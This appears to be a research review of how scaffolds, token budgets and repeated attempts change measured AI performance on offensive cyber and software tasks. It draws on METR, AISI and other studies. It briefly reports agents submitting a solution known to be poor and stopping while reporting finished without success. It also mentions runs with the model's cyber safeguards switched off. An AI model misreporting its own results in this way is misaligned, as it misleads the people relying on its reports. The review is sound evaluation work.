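MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 are more specialised than the scaffolds behind many published capability scores. In February 2026, METR checked whether its general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, were lowering models' scores in its time-horizon tests, which consist largely of software tasks. ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model gives advice, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR compared ReAct with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5 in both, and Triframe with Codex, running GPT-5 in both.

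Claude Code had a longer time horizon than the scaffold it was compared with in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. A researcher makes each bootstrap sample by drawing at random from the results already collected, allowing repeats, and then recalculates both horizons. Many such samples show how easily a different selection of tasks could have reversed the ranking. Claude Code's share is about what two equally good scaffolds would produce. The 14.5% for Codex favours Triframe, but a difference usually counts as statistically significant only if the share is below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

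These percentages do not measure the size of the gap between the scaffolds. A scaffold with a tiny but very consistent advantage could win nearly every sample, while one with a large advantage measured on a few variable tasks might win only 80%. Even when the share is near 50%, there could be a real difference that the test was too noisy to detect. The result does rule out the large and obvious advantage that METR's critics had expected the commercial products to have.

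METR's comparison slightly favoured its own scaffolds, because it used ReAct with Opus 4.5 and Triframe with GPT-5, the pairings that preliminary runs had suggested worked better. METR also added messages to both off-the-shelf agents showing how many tokens remained, so neither ran exactly as shipped.

Some of the products' failures happened because no user was present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a short report that offered further help. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. An analyst could have told either agent to continue, so fully automatic tests may understate what these products can do in interactive use.

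### Results on both sides

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured advantage for a recent tuned scaffold. Its system does defensive work, auditing the code of AI agents for security flaws before release. One agent searches the code and writes possible weaknesses into a structured report, and a second tests them against a running copy. With GPT-5.1-Codex, the system succeeded on 59.3% of 72 known vulnerabilities, averaged over three runs. The off-the-shelf agent Codex succeeded on 38.4% with its default token cap, and on 46.3% with a cap matched to AgentXploit's token use.

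Under matched caps, AgentXploit led by 11 points where an attacker could reach the flaw directly, and by about 20 points on the 13 tasks where harmful input arrived through something the audited program reads, such as a document. An agent has to follow that input through several parts of the program to find these flaws. A written record of partial findings plausibly helps with that, but Liang and colleagues did not test the record separately from the system's other features.

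Off-the-shelf agents did about as well as a basic ReAct scaffold on *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can keep access to a machine that is already compromised. Each model had three attempts at each of 203 tasks in ReAct, and three of the models were also run in Claude Code or Codex. The products' safety policies blocked all three attempts at 22 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and at six tasks for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code. The paper excludes these tasks and reports that models scored 1.0 to 3.3 points higher in the products than in ReAct. If the blocked tasks are counted as failures, which is closer to a defender's experience, GPT-5.6 Sol scores lower in Codex than in ReAct.

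*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) compares three agent products, Codex, OpenHands and Pi, with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line. The test involves software development rather than security. It has 58 chains, in each of which an agent handles 20 requests in a row on one project, building each time on the code it left behind. Each product was run with four models. None of the 12 combinations completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent did with the same model, and five did clearly worse.

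The table puts the security results next to two of the BOBA results, with blocked tasks counted as failures.

| Study and model | Researchers' scaffold | Off-the-shelf agent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhakal and colleagues, GPT-5 | MAPTA, 76.9% | Codex, 67.3% | +9.6 |
| Dhakal and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | PentestGPT V2, 85.0% | Codex, 79.8% | +5.2 |
| Liang and colleagues, GPT-5.1-Codex | AgentXploit, 59.3% | Codex, 46.3% | +13.0 |
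| Chen and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | ReAct, 31.5% | Claude Code, 32.5% | −1.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | ReAct, 42.4% | Codex, 39.9% | +2.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 | ReAct, 40.4% | Claude Code, 42.4% | −2.0 |
| Cuadron and Gupta, Claude Opus 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent, 67.2% | Codex, 53.4% | +13.8 |
| Cuadron and Gupta, GPT-5.6 Sol | mini-SWE-agent, 55.2% | Codex, 48.3% | +6.9 |

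Only the first three rows involve a scaffold tuned for security, and the tuned scaffold does better in all three. Developers of these scaffolds choose which results to publish, so the true average advantage may be smaller. The ReAct rows show almost no difference, which agrees with METR's result.

The BOBA differences look larger partly because chains magnify small differences in success per request. If requests succeeded independently, an agent with a 97% success rate per request would complete 54% of 20-request chains, and one with a 94% rate would complete 29%. The results also varied by model. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 32 chains in mini-SWE-agent and only 15 in Codex, and it broke working features far more often in all three products than in mini-SWE-agent.

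### When a scaffold effect is a token effect

Suppose scaffold A solves the same tasks as scaffold B but needs only a fraction *c* of the tokens for each. If B's score at a budget of *b* tokens is *S*_B(*b*), then A's is

*S*_A(*b*) = *S*_B(*b*/*c*).

With *c* = ½, switching from B to A has the same effect as doubling B's token budget, so it raises the score a lot where the capability curve is steep and hardly at all where it is flat. If a scaffold instead gives the model a new ability, its advantage remains even when both agents have more tokens than they can use.

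In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 software tasks in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. In the first run, which had no token cap, the scaffolds scored 82.7%, 82.9% and 82.7%. Liu and Han then rescored the same runs, counting a run as failed if it had written more than about 7,900 tokens, the median for the three scaffolds together. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%, widening the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 0.2 points to about 20.

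The ranking under the cap followed how much the model wrote in each scaffold. It could change under a cap on all tokens, because Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Mini-SWE-agent can still use more tokens in total if a model takes more steps in it. On one set of hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and because of the longer record, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in the share solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per run than the cheapest.

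A scaffold also affects how soon an agent stops trying. In the XBOW test, all three coding agents had the same $0.75 cap, but Codex spent an average of $0.27 per task and the other two less than $0.12, partly because they stopped earlier on tasks they were failing. Two passes with OpenCode solved a combined 67 tasks for $23.86, and two with Pi solved 65 for $24.00, while one pass with Codex solved 70 for $27.71. Most of Codex's lead therefore disappears at roughly equal cost, if the defender can tell which of the two attempts worked.

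By the same calculation, MAPTA's main advantage over Codex on this test was its lower cost. Two Codex passes solved 81 tasks, one more than MAPTA, but cost $55.42, compared with MAPTA's reported $21.38. PentestGPT V2's median cost of $0.18 per task isn't directly comparable with Codex's average of $0.49 with GPT-5.2, because a few expensive failures can raise an average without moving a median. Codex's failed runs with that model cost almost six times as much as its successful ones.

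AgentXploit's lead is harder to explain by tokens alone. Liang and colleagues gave Codex a default cap of 40,000 tokens per task. It reached that cap in 29 of 216 runs, and in 92 it stopped and reported that it was finished without having succeeded. In the runs with larger budgets, they also told Codex to continue until it succeeded or ran out of tokens, so the rise from 38.4% to 46.3% reflects a new instruction as well as a larger budget. Codex still used an average of only 76,000 tokens per task under the matched cap, while AgentXploit used 108,000. Raising the cap further, to 160,000, gave nearly the same score, 45.8%. Giving a single Codex run more tokens would therefore probably not have closed the 13-point gap, although several fresh runs might have closed part of it.

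These budgets were all small. In the XBOW test with GPT-5, Codex averaged about 880,000 tokens per task, roughly 30 times what it used in AgentXploit's default comparison. The tasks differ, so the two figures do not show how many tokens AgentXploit's tasks need. But the 38.4% result is a poor estimate of what defenders would get from Codex as shipped, because they would not normally have a 40,000-token cap.

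Claude Code's score with Opus 4.5 still seemed to be rising at 8 million tokens, so METR reran it with 32 million. The time horizon barely changed, so the token limit is unlikely to be the reason Claude Code showed no advantage.

### How much scaffolds explain for recent models

Scores vary even when the model and scaffold stay the same, so any estimate of a scaffold's effect has to allow for that variation. Liu and Han measured it by rerunning the same model in the same scaffold, then used it as a baseline. On 45 hard software tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of outcomes. Switching among Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of tasks, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

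Individual features of a scaffold also seem to matter less with a strong model. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks in an unmodified Claude Code. It solved between 34 and 37 when Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools, removed the command line, or installed a year-old release. In Palisade's 2024 test, by comparison, changing how the scaffold read commands reduced the number of tasks solved by eight, out of 85.

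For recent models, the best estimate is that a scaffold built for security work adds about 5 to 13 points over Codex in a single attempt. The upper figure comes from one study with small budgets, and a second run could provide part of the advantage at the lower end. The general scaffolds used by METR and by Chen and colleagues show no consistent advantage over Codex or Claude Code. If an evaluator uses one of these general scaffolds, it explains little or none of the gap between the elicited score and a defender's score, and most of the gap must come from the budget, the number of attempts or the feedback. The estimate for security scaffolds is based on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex and GPT-5.2, which are several releases old, and the advantage may be smaller with stronger models.

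Some pairings of model and scaffold can still perform badly. Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, a small model they ran locally. The model's replies sometimes exceeded OpenCode's length limit, and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue. Of the 34 runs that ended this way, 33 failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Defenders who run open models on their own hardware therefore have good reason to try more than one scaffold, and to read some of the failed runs before blaming the model.

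## How scores fall when the token budget is cut

Cutting the token budget from 50 million to 2.5 million may sharply lower a model's score on cyber tasks. The size of the drop depends mostly on how long the tasks are and how new the model is. Switching from a general scaffold to Codex or Claude Code usually has little effect on a recent model's score.

### Reading a lower score off the curve

In McFadyen and colleagues' capability curves, a run counts as 0 until the agent first succeeds and as 1 from then on. The score *S*(*b*) at a budget of *b* tokens is the average over all runs.

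Suppose an evaluator makes five runs, each with a cap of 50 million tokens. Four first succeed at 0.8, 2, 9 and 41 million tokens, and the fifth reaches the cap without succeeding. The score is 80% at 50 million tokens, 60% at 10 million and 40% at 2.5 million. A defender who needs a score of 60% has to allow 9 million tokens per run. The score can't fall as the budget grows, because a run keeps its credit once it has succeeded. If the score is still rising at the cap, it is only a lower bound on the score with a larger budget, since the fifth run might have succeeded at 60 million.

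Long runs can exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. The smallest window among the models McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens, so they used context compaction. Whenever the record of the run passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary, and the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with it. The agent then continued from there, possibly without a detail that mattered.

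A rough calculation shows how much large budgets depend on compaction. If an agent's record again grows by 1,000 tokens at every step, a budget of 2.5 million tokens allows about 70 steps, and the record never gets long enough to need a summary. Without compaction, the record would fill a 200,000-token window after 200 steps and 20 million tokens, so the other 30 million tokens of a 50-million budget would be useless. With compaction to a summary of 10,000 tokens, the same budget allows roughly 700 steps. An evaluator who raises the cap without adding compaction may therefore see scores plateau for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability.

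### Equal gains per doubling

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran on their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent loop. Both tested models released before November 2025 and models released during that month. Success rates rose with the budget for older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A defender who stops every run at 10 million tokens would get no solutions to those tasks, and would also miss late successes on tasks that a model sometimes solves sooner.

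AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. With *g* for the gain per doubling, that gives

*S*(*b*) ≈ *S*(*b*₀) + *g* · log₂(*b*/*b*₀).

As an illustration, AISI describes a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The larger budget is 4.6 doublings above the smaller one, so *g* is about 5.4 points per doubling. Halving the budget from 50 million to 25 million lowers the score by 5.4 points, from 30%, and saves up to 25 million tokens per run. Halving it from 4 million to 2 million also lowers the score by 5.4 points, but that is more than half of the model's score at 4 million, and the cut saves at most 2 million tokens. A defender therefore benefits from the first cuts but loses far too much performance for the few tokens saved by the last ones.

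The gain in score from each tenfold increase in tokens may shrink at very large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rated the solutions of four agent systems at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo points as in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Drawing independent solutions and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because if one side draws ten solutions and the other draws one, the side with ten has the best solution ten times in eleven. All four systems kept improving, but in the pooled results each gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase by the largest budgets. Cutting a very large budget may therefore lower scores less than a rule of equal gains per tenfold increase predicts.

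Long runs cost less than one might expect from their token counts. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and none reached $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 on its easier tasks and up to $20 on most of the hard ones, though a few hard tasks averaged close to $100. A hospital could afford such a run for one suspicious server, but a weekly check of 1,000 programs at $10 each would cost over half a million dollars a year.

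The cap also changes how many tokens are used per success. On difficult tasks, both teams found that this number fell at first as the budget grew, because very short runs hardly ever succeed. It later rose because the extra tokens mostly went to runs in which the agent had already gone wrong. The budget that minimizes tokens per success can be far below the one an evaluator uses. In AISI's illustration, if every run used its whole allowance, a success would take 40 million tokens under the 2-million cap and 167 million under the 50-million cap. A defender with plenty of easy flaws to find would sensibly choose the small cap and give up the hard ones.

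### Longer tasks run out first

In July 2026, AISI compared the length of a task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. If *h* is the time a skilled person takes, the tokens needed grow roughly as a power law,

tokens ≈ *c* · *h*^*p*,

with *p* between about 0.7 and 1.0. When the human time doubles, the tokens double if *p* is 1 and grow by a factor of 1.6 if *p* is 0.7. Because AISI used the cheapest successful run for each task, wasteful agents are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A fixed cap therefore stops the longest tasks first and leaves the short ones nearly untouched.

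If tokens were the only limit, cutting the budget from 50 million to 2.5 million would make the longest solvable task 20 times shorter with *p* at 1, and about 70 times shorter with *p* at 0.7. The leading models' measured 80% horizon fell only sevenfold, from about 14 hours to 2. This is probably because models also fail long tasks for lack of skill, even with 50 million tokens, and a smaller budget doesn't change the result on those tasks.

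The power law is too loose for setting the budget of a single job because, as AISI notes, tasks scatter widely around the trend. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week of work billions. This is steeper than its fitted exponents. Going from one hour to a 40-hour week multiplies the tokens by about a thousand under the rule of thumb, but by somewhere between 13 and 40 under the fitted exponents.

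The 14-hour figure is also rough. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the institute's suite in May 2026 took a person 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. With 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of these tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. A twentyfold cut would therefore not have lowered the strongest model's score on those tasks. This is hard to reconcile with a horizon of only 2 hours for the leading models at the same budget, so the sevenfold fall is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

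AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap for its trend line even though it knows the cap understates what models can do. Without the cap, the strongest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon.

### Budgets on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to carry out a whole attack, whereas each capture-the-flag task tests one skill. Folkerts and colleagues described the best-known range, The Last Ones, in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (2026). The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to McFadyen and colleagues, this takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between machines. The agent ran in a basic ReAct scaffold with standard hacking tools and had up to 100 million tokens.

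AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range. No model AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The curve for a range usually plots the average number of steps completed, so it falls gradually as the budget shrinks, but the chance of a complete attack on this range drops to zero below 30 million tokens. A developer worried about data theft needs to know the chance of a complete attack. The average number of steps may still be useful to a defender who uses the agent to test her own network, because each completed step can expose a weakness she could fix.

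With up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. AISI expected an even larger budget to help. Scores on a range can level off for different reasons. McFadyen and colleagues found plateaus for the oldest and newest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps and had few left to gain.

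The cost of a given token budget also varies widely between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For $85, a defender could buy about 70 times as many tokens from DeepSeek V4-Pro as from Opus 4.5, but the DeepSeek model got less far on the range than Sonnet 4.5 did.

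The newest results come from a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. A mistake in the set-up had given the model a head start, its cyber safeguards were off, and no security team was watching the network. Even so, $50 is less than one full-length run on The Last Ones cost with Opus 4.5. A newer model can do a harder job for less money, so a budget that seemed generous for one generation of models may be ordinary for the next.

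### The cut expressed in months

The sevenfold fall in the time horizon equals about 2.8 doublings, since log₂ 7 is about 2.8. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the leading models' 80% horizon on its cyber tasks, measured at 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend continued, 2.8 doublings would take about 13 months, so a defender limited to 2.5 million tokens per task would wait about that long for a model that can do within this limit what the leading models now do with 50 million.

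If any single model is left out, AISI's doubling time falls between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the delay between 11.5 and 14 months. The Decoder reports that a Lyptus Research study found a slower doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, which would make the delay 16 months.

The defender's lag is shorter if it is calculated from the trend at high budgets. For models released in the year to July 2026, AISI found that the horizon rose about 60% more steeply at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Dividing the doubling time of 4.7 months by 1.6 gives 2.9 months, so 2.8 doublings take about 8 months. This is an estimate of how long ago an evaluator with 50 million tokens would have measured the 2-hour horizon that the defender has today. The 13-month figure is an estimate of how long the defender's own horizon will take to reach 14 hours. The two figures differ because the horizon has been growing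 faster at large budgets. If both trends held, the ratio between the two horizons would double about every 8 months.

Neither number is precise, because the calculation combines the 4.7 months, which cover the period since late 2024, with the 60%, which covers a single year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the 4.7-month trend, and a faster trend would shorten both delays. The calculation also assumes that the defender gets each new model on release and never raises her budget, even if tokens become cheaper.

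### Tests where more tokens added little

By contrast, government testers from nine participants, including the UK, Japan and the European Commission, found in January 2026 that doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost nothing to scores. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran two unnamed models at both budgets on capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench and InterCode, and used the same runs to work out how the models would have done with as little as 10,000 tokens. Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

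One of them, Model E, hit the token limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, but doubling the limit barely changed its score. In 28.9% of its runs, it repeated exactly the same action for three or more turns in a row, and a larger budget allows more repetition. Model F repeated itself less often and usually gave up long before the limit. A defender whose agent stops with an "out of tokens" message should therefore check what it was doing before paying for a longer run.

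The exercise is weaker evidence against large budgets than it first appears. Doubling the budget adds only about five points even in AISI's illustration, and the testers had no 5-million-token result for Model F on Cybench. Their highest budget was a tenth of AISI's. The calculated scores at smaller budgets are more informative, since they cover a wide range of budgets and flatten early. But the two models solved only about 10% and 8% of the Cybench tasks, while Model F had already solved more than 50% of the easier InterCode tasks with 125,000 tokens. Weak models gain little from a longer run when the tasks are either very hard or fairly easy. This fits AISI's account, in which many models' scores levelled off quickly until late 2025.

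More recent open-weight models do seem to benefit from large budgets. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per attempt, so it must gain roughly as much from the additional tokens. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

On software tasks, the effect of cutting the token budget depends on where the cut begins. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, from 16 million to 30 million tokens, scores rose by 0.3 points. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, going from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points. Yet AISI reports a gain of about 25% on these two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million. An evaluator could therefore halve a 30-million-token budget on such tasks with little effect on scores, but a defender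 capped at 1 million would still score considerably lower.

### Why newer models lose more

A token cap that rules out a ten-hour task lowers the score of a model that could solve it in a long run, but not the score of a weaker model that could not solve it at any budget. Being able to solve more tasks is progress in what McFadyen and colleagues call reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its runs. They distinguish reach from reliability, which is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and from efficiency, which is how few tokens it needs for them.

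Newer models could solve more of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks and solved them more reliably, especially the harder ones. They also gained more from extra tokens. Across ten models, the rank correlation between release date and the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model gained more than every older one. In one case AISI describes, cutting the budget from 50 million to 2.5 million tokens reduced a recent model's time horizon from about 4 hours to 40 minutes.

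On the 27 of 71 tasks that all ten models could solve, the newest model used about 60% fewer output tokens than the oldest, according to the fitted trend. A defender whose work consists of such tasks may therefore lose less from a tight token cap after upgrading to a newer model. The cap causes larger losses on hard tasks that older models could not do at all. Upgrading does not always help, as AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

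One possible cause is how developers train the models. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Tillman (2026) notes that a model practises each training task with a limited amount of computing. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 seem to have stopped improving once they used that much computing on a task. If such a model had practised with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning, raising its budget to a million would not have helped. Some recent models keep improving well past their training limit, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, so a small cap lowers their scores much more. Tillman thinks developers began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. That timing fits the change AISI saw from November 2025. However, outsiders can't test the explanation directly because they don't know how much computing developers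 use for each training task.

### Reporting the budget with the score

AISI's main advice is to publish the whole curve of performance against token budget instead of a single score, particularly when performance may still be rising at the cap. It reports reach and reliability at each budget so that readers can tell a weak model from a strong one that ran out of tokens. It is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which involves raising the budget until the model's reach stops growing, because a low score below that point may reflect the cap.

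Deciding when growth has stopped takes a rule. McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling before the cap and calculate

*g* = [*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

which is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below 1 as a plateau. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 61.5% at 50 million, *g* is 5 and the curve is still rising. By this test, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks. But the test is very sensitive. Five runs on each of 71 tasks make 355 runs, so two late successes are enough to put *g* at 1.9. A model can pass as "still improving" when a defender would gain almost nothing from doubling her budget again.

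Of 61 published sources of scores on the benchmarks McFadyen and colleagues used, 42 gave no token limit. AISI asks testers to state their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. Complete curves of score against token budget are rare partly because they are expensive to produce. Some evaluations now take hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026). AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps running tasks where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. AISI is also trying to forecast scores at high budgets from cheaper runs.

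Forecasting scores at larger budgets helps people who worry about well-funded attackers, but a defender needs the scores at small budgets. If testers published those, the hospital analyst could look up the score at her limit of 2 million tokens. She would still have to lower it somewhat, because the agent in AISI's cyber runs received confirmation when it succeeded, and it won't get that on her server.

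## Many attempts and knowing which one worked

Extra attempts help only as far as the user can tell good results from bad ones. An evaluator who runs an agent ten times on a capture-the-flag task can count the flags afterwards. If the hospital analyst runs the same agent ten times on her own server, she gets ten reports and has to work out which of them, if any, describes a real flaw.

### Calculating pass@k

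The obvious way to measure pass@2 is to run every task twice, but the result would be noisy. Evaluators usually make more runs than that and average over every possible selection. Suppose an agent makes *n* runs at a task and *c* of them succeed. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those selections contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

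McFadyen and colleagues use this formula and credit it to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and others.

If an agent makes five runs, A to E, and only A and D succeed, three of the ten possible pairs (B and C, B and E, C and E) contain no success, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. With *k* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary success rate, 40%. A cruder method is to treat 40% as the agent's true chance of success and calculate 1 − 0.6² = 64%. This estimate is too low on average because it effectively lets the same run appear twice in a pair. The score for a whole test is the average of the pass@*k* estimates for its tasks.

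### Why an average cannot be extrapolated

The formula needs at least *k* runs at every task. Extrapolating from the single-attempt score would save money, but the result can be badly wrong. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of attempts on 250 tasks that involve finding and repairing security flaws. If every attempt at every task had an independent 67.1% chance of success, four attempts would all fail with a probability of 0.329⁴, or 1.2%. Pass@4 would then be 98.8%, but the measured figure was 79.2%.

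| Result of four attempts | Tasks expected at equal difficulty | Tasks observed |
|---|---|---|
| All four succeed | 51 | 132 |
| One to three succeed | 196 | 66 |
| None succeeds | 3 | 52 |

On most tasks, the agent succeeded in every attempt or in none. Extra attempts can help only with the other 66 tasks.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives pass@k as 1 minus the average of (1 − *p*)^*k* over all tasks, where *p* is the chance of success on a particular task. Hard tasks dominate that average. If *p* is 90% for one task and 10% for another, the mean is 50%, which suggests a pass@4 of 94%. The actual pass@4 is 67%, because the second task still fails all four times about two-thirds of the time. Extrapolating from the mean always overestimates pass@k unless all tasks are equally hard. The two Codex passes on the XBOW web tasks fit the same pattern. Together they solved 78% of the tasks,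 compared with the 89% predicted from the average score.

When the number of attempts per task, *k*, is large, the share of tasks still unsolved depends almost entirely on how many tasks have a tiny but non-zero chance of success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this share shrinks roughly as *k*^(−*b*) if the density of per-attempt success rates *p* behaves like *p*^(*b*−1) near zero. With *b* = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. By contrast, if every task had a 67.1% chance of success per attempt, each extra attempt would cut the unsolved share by about two thirds.

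*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example with an older and much smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose average success rate on 128 mathematics problems was 27% per try. The measured rates for individual problems give an average 61% chance of solving a problem at least once in ten tries. That chance would be 96% if all the problems were equally hard, but the model almost never solved 44 of them.

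### Choosing an answer without an oracle

Pass@k counts a success whether or not the user could have known which attempt worked. Attackers often can know. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call offensive success "self-certifying" because a captured flag, a crash or a working exploit proves that the attempt worked. Claims that code is vulnerable or that a patch is complete need further checking. In their example, several parts of a file server build file paths from user input. An attacker needs only one of these parts to read files outside the shared folder, but a defender has to find and fix them all without breaking downloads. A patch that blocks the known attack may leave the other parts vulnerable.

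Iyengar's formula shows what an imperfect check does to repeated attempts. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, and suppose the check accepts a correct result with probability *τ* and a wrong one with probability *f*. The user makes *N* attempts and picks at random among the accepted ones. The chance of ending up with a correct result is

(*a*/*s*) · (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*), where *a* = *τp* and *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

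Here *s* is the chance that the check accepts an attempt, correct or not, and *a*/*s* is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the success rate cannot exceed *a*/*s*. Suppose *p* is 20% and the check accepts 90% of correct results and 10% of wrong ones. A single attempt yields a correct, accepted result 18% of the time. Ten attempts raise this to 66%, and a thousand raise it only to 69%. Pass@k for the same task is 89% at ten attempts and practically 100% at a thousand.

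On one set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that accuracy from submitting the most common answer levelled off at about 43%, although the samples included a correct answer for 98% of the problems.

Results that pass a check are also least reliable on the hardest tasks, where a user makes the most attempts. Suppose a check accepts every correct result and 1% of wrong ones. If half of all attempts at a task are correct, about 1% of the accepted results are wrong. If only 1% of attempts are correct, about half of the accepted results are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this pattern for mathematical reasoning. The pattern implies that an analyst should distrust a result that passes her check only after a long series of failures. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reaches a stronger conclusion for programming tasks. It penalizes code that passes its tests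 but has subtle bugs, and finds that the benefit of more attempts soon levels off and can turn negative.

A defender could ask one or more other models to check the first model's answers. This helps less than it would if the models' mistakes were independent. On one set of mathematics problems, about a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight model judges that Iyengar examined. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements can even lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose half of all answers are right, and a judge accepts a right answer nine times in ten. Half of the wrong answers are plausible, and the judge accepts these six times in ten. It never accepts the rest. After one judgement, 75% of the accepted answers are right. A majority vote over very many judgements accepts every right answer and every plausible wrong one, so only 67% of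 the accepted answers are right. Real judges met the condition for this effect on the mathematics problems, but not on a set of science questions.

### Resubmission and parallel runs on software tasks

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much an agent gains from being able to submit more than one answer in the same run. After each submission, the agent was told either whether its answer was correct or only that it had been saved. In both cases, it was then prompted to refine the answer or try a different approach. A run ended when the agent ran out of tokens or submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Runs with correctness feedback also ended at the first correct answer.

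In a separate analysis, they divided a fixed total of tokens among several independent runs and calculated pass@k. The table gives averages over six models.

| Measure | SWE-Bench Pro | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from resubmission with feedback | +16.0 points | +12.4 points |
| Gain from resubmission without feedback | +12.7 points | +8.4 points |
| Submissions needed for 90% of the gain, with feedback | 3 | 5 |
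| Submissions needed for 90% of the gain, without feedback | 4 | 14 |
| Score with all tokens in one run | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Score with the same tokens split over ten runs | 70.1% | 72.0% |

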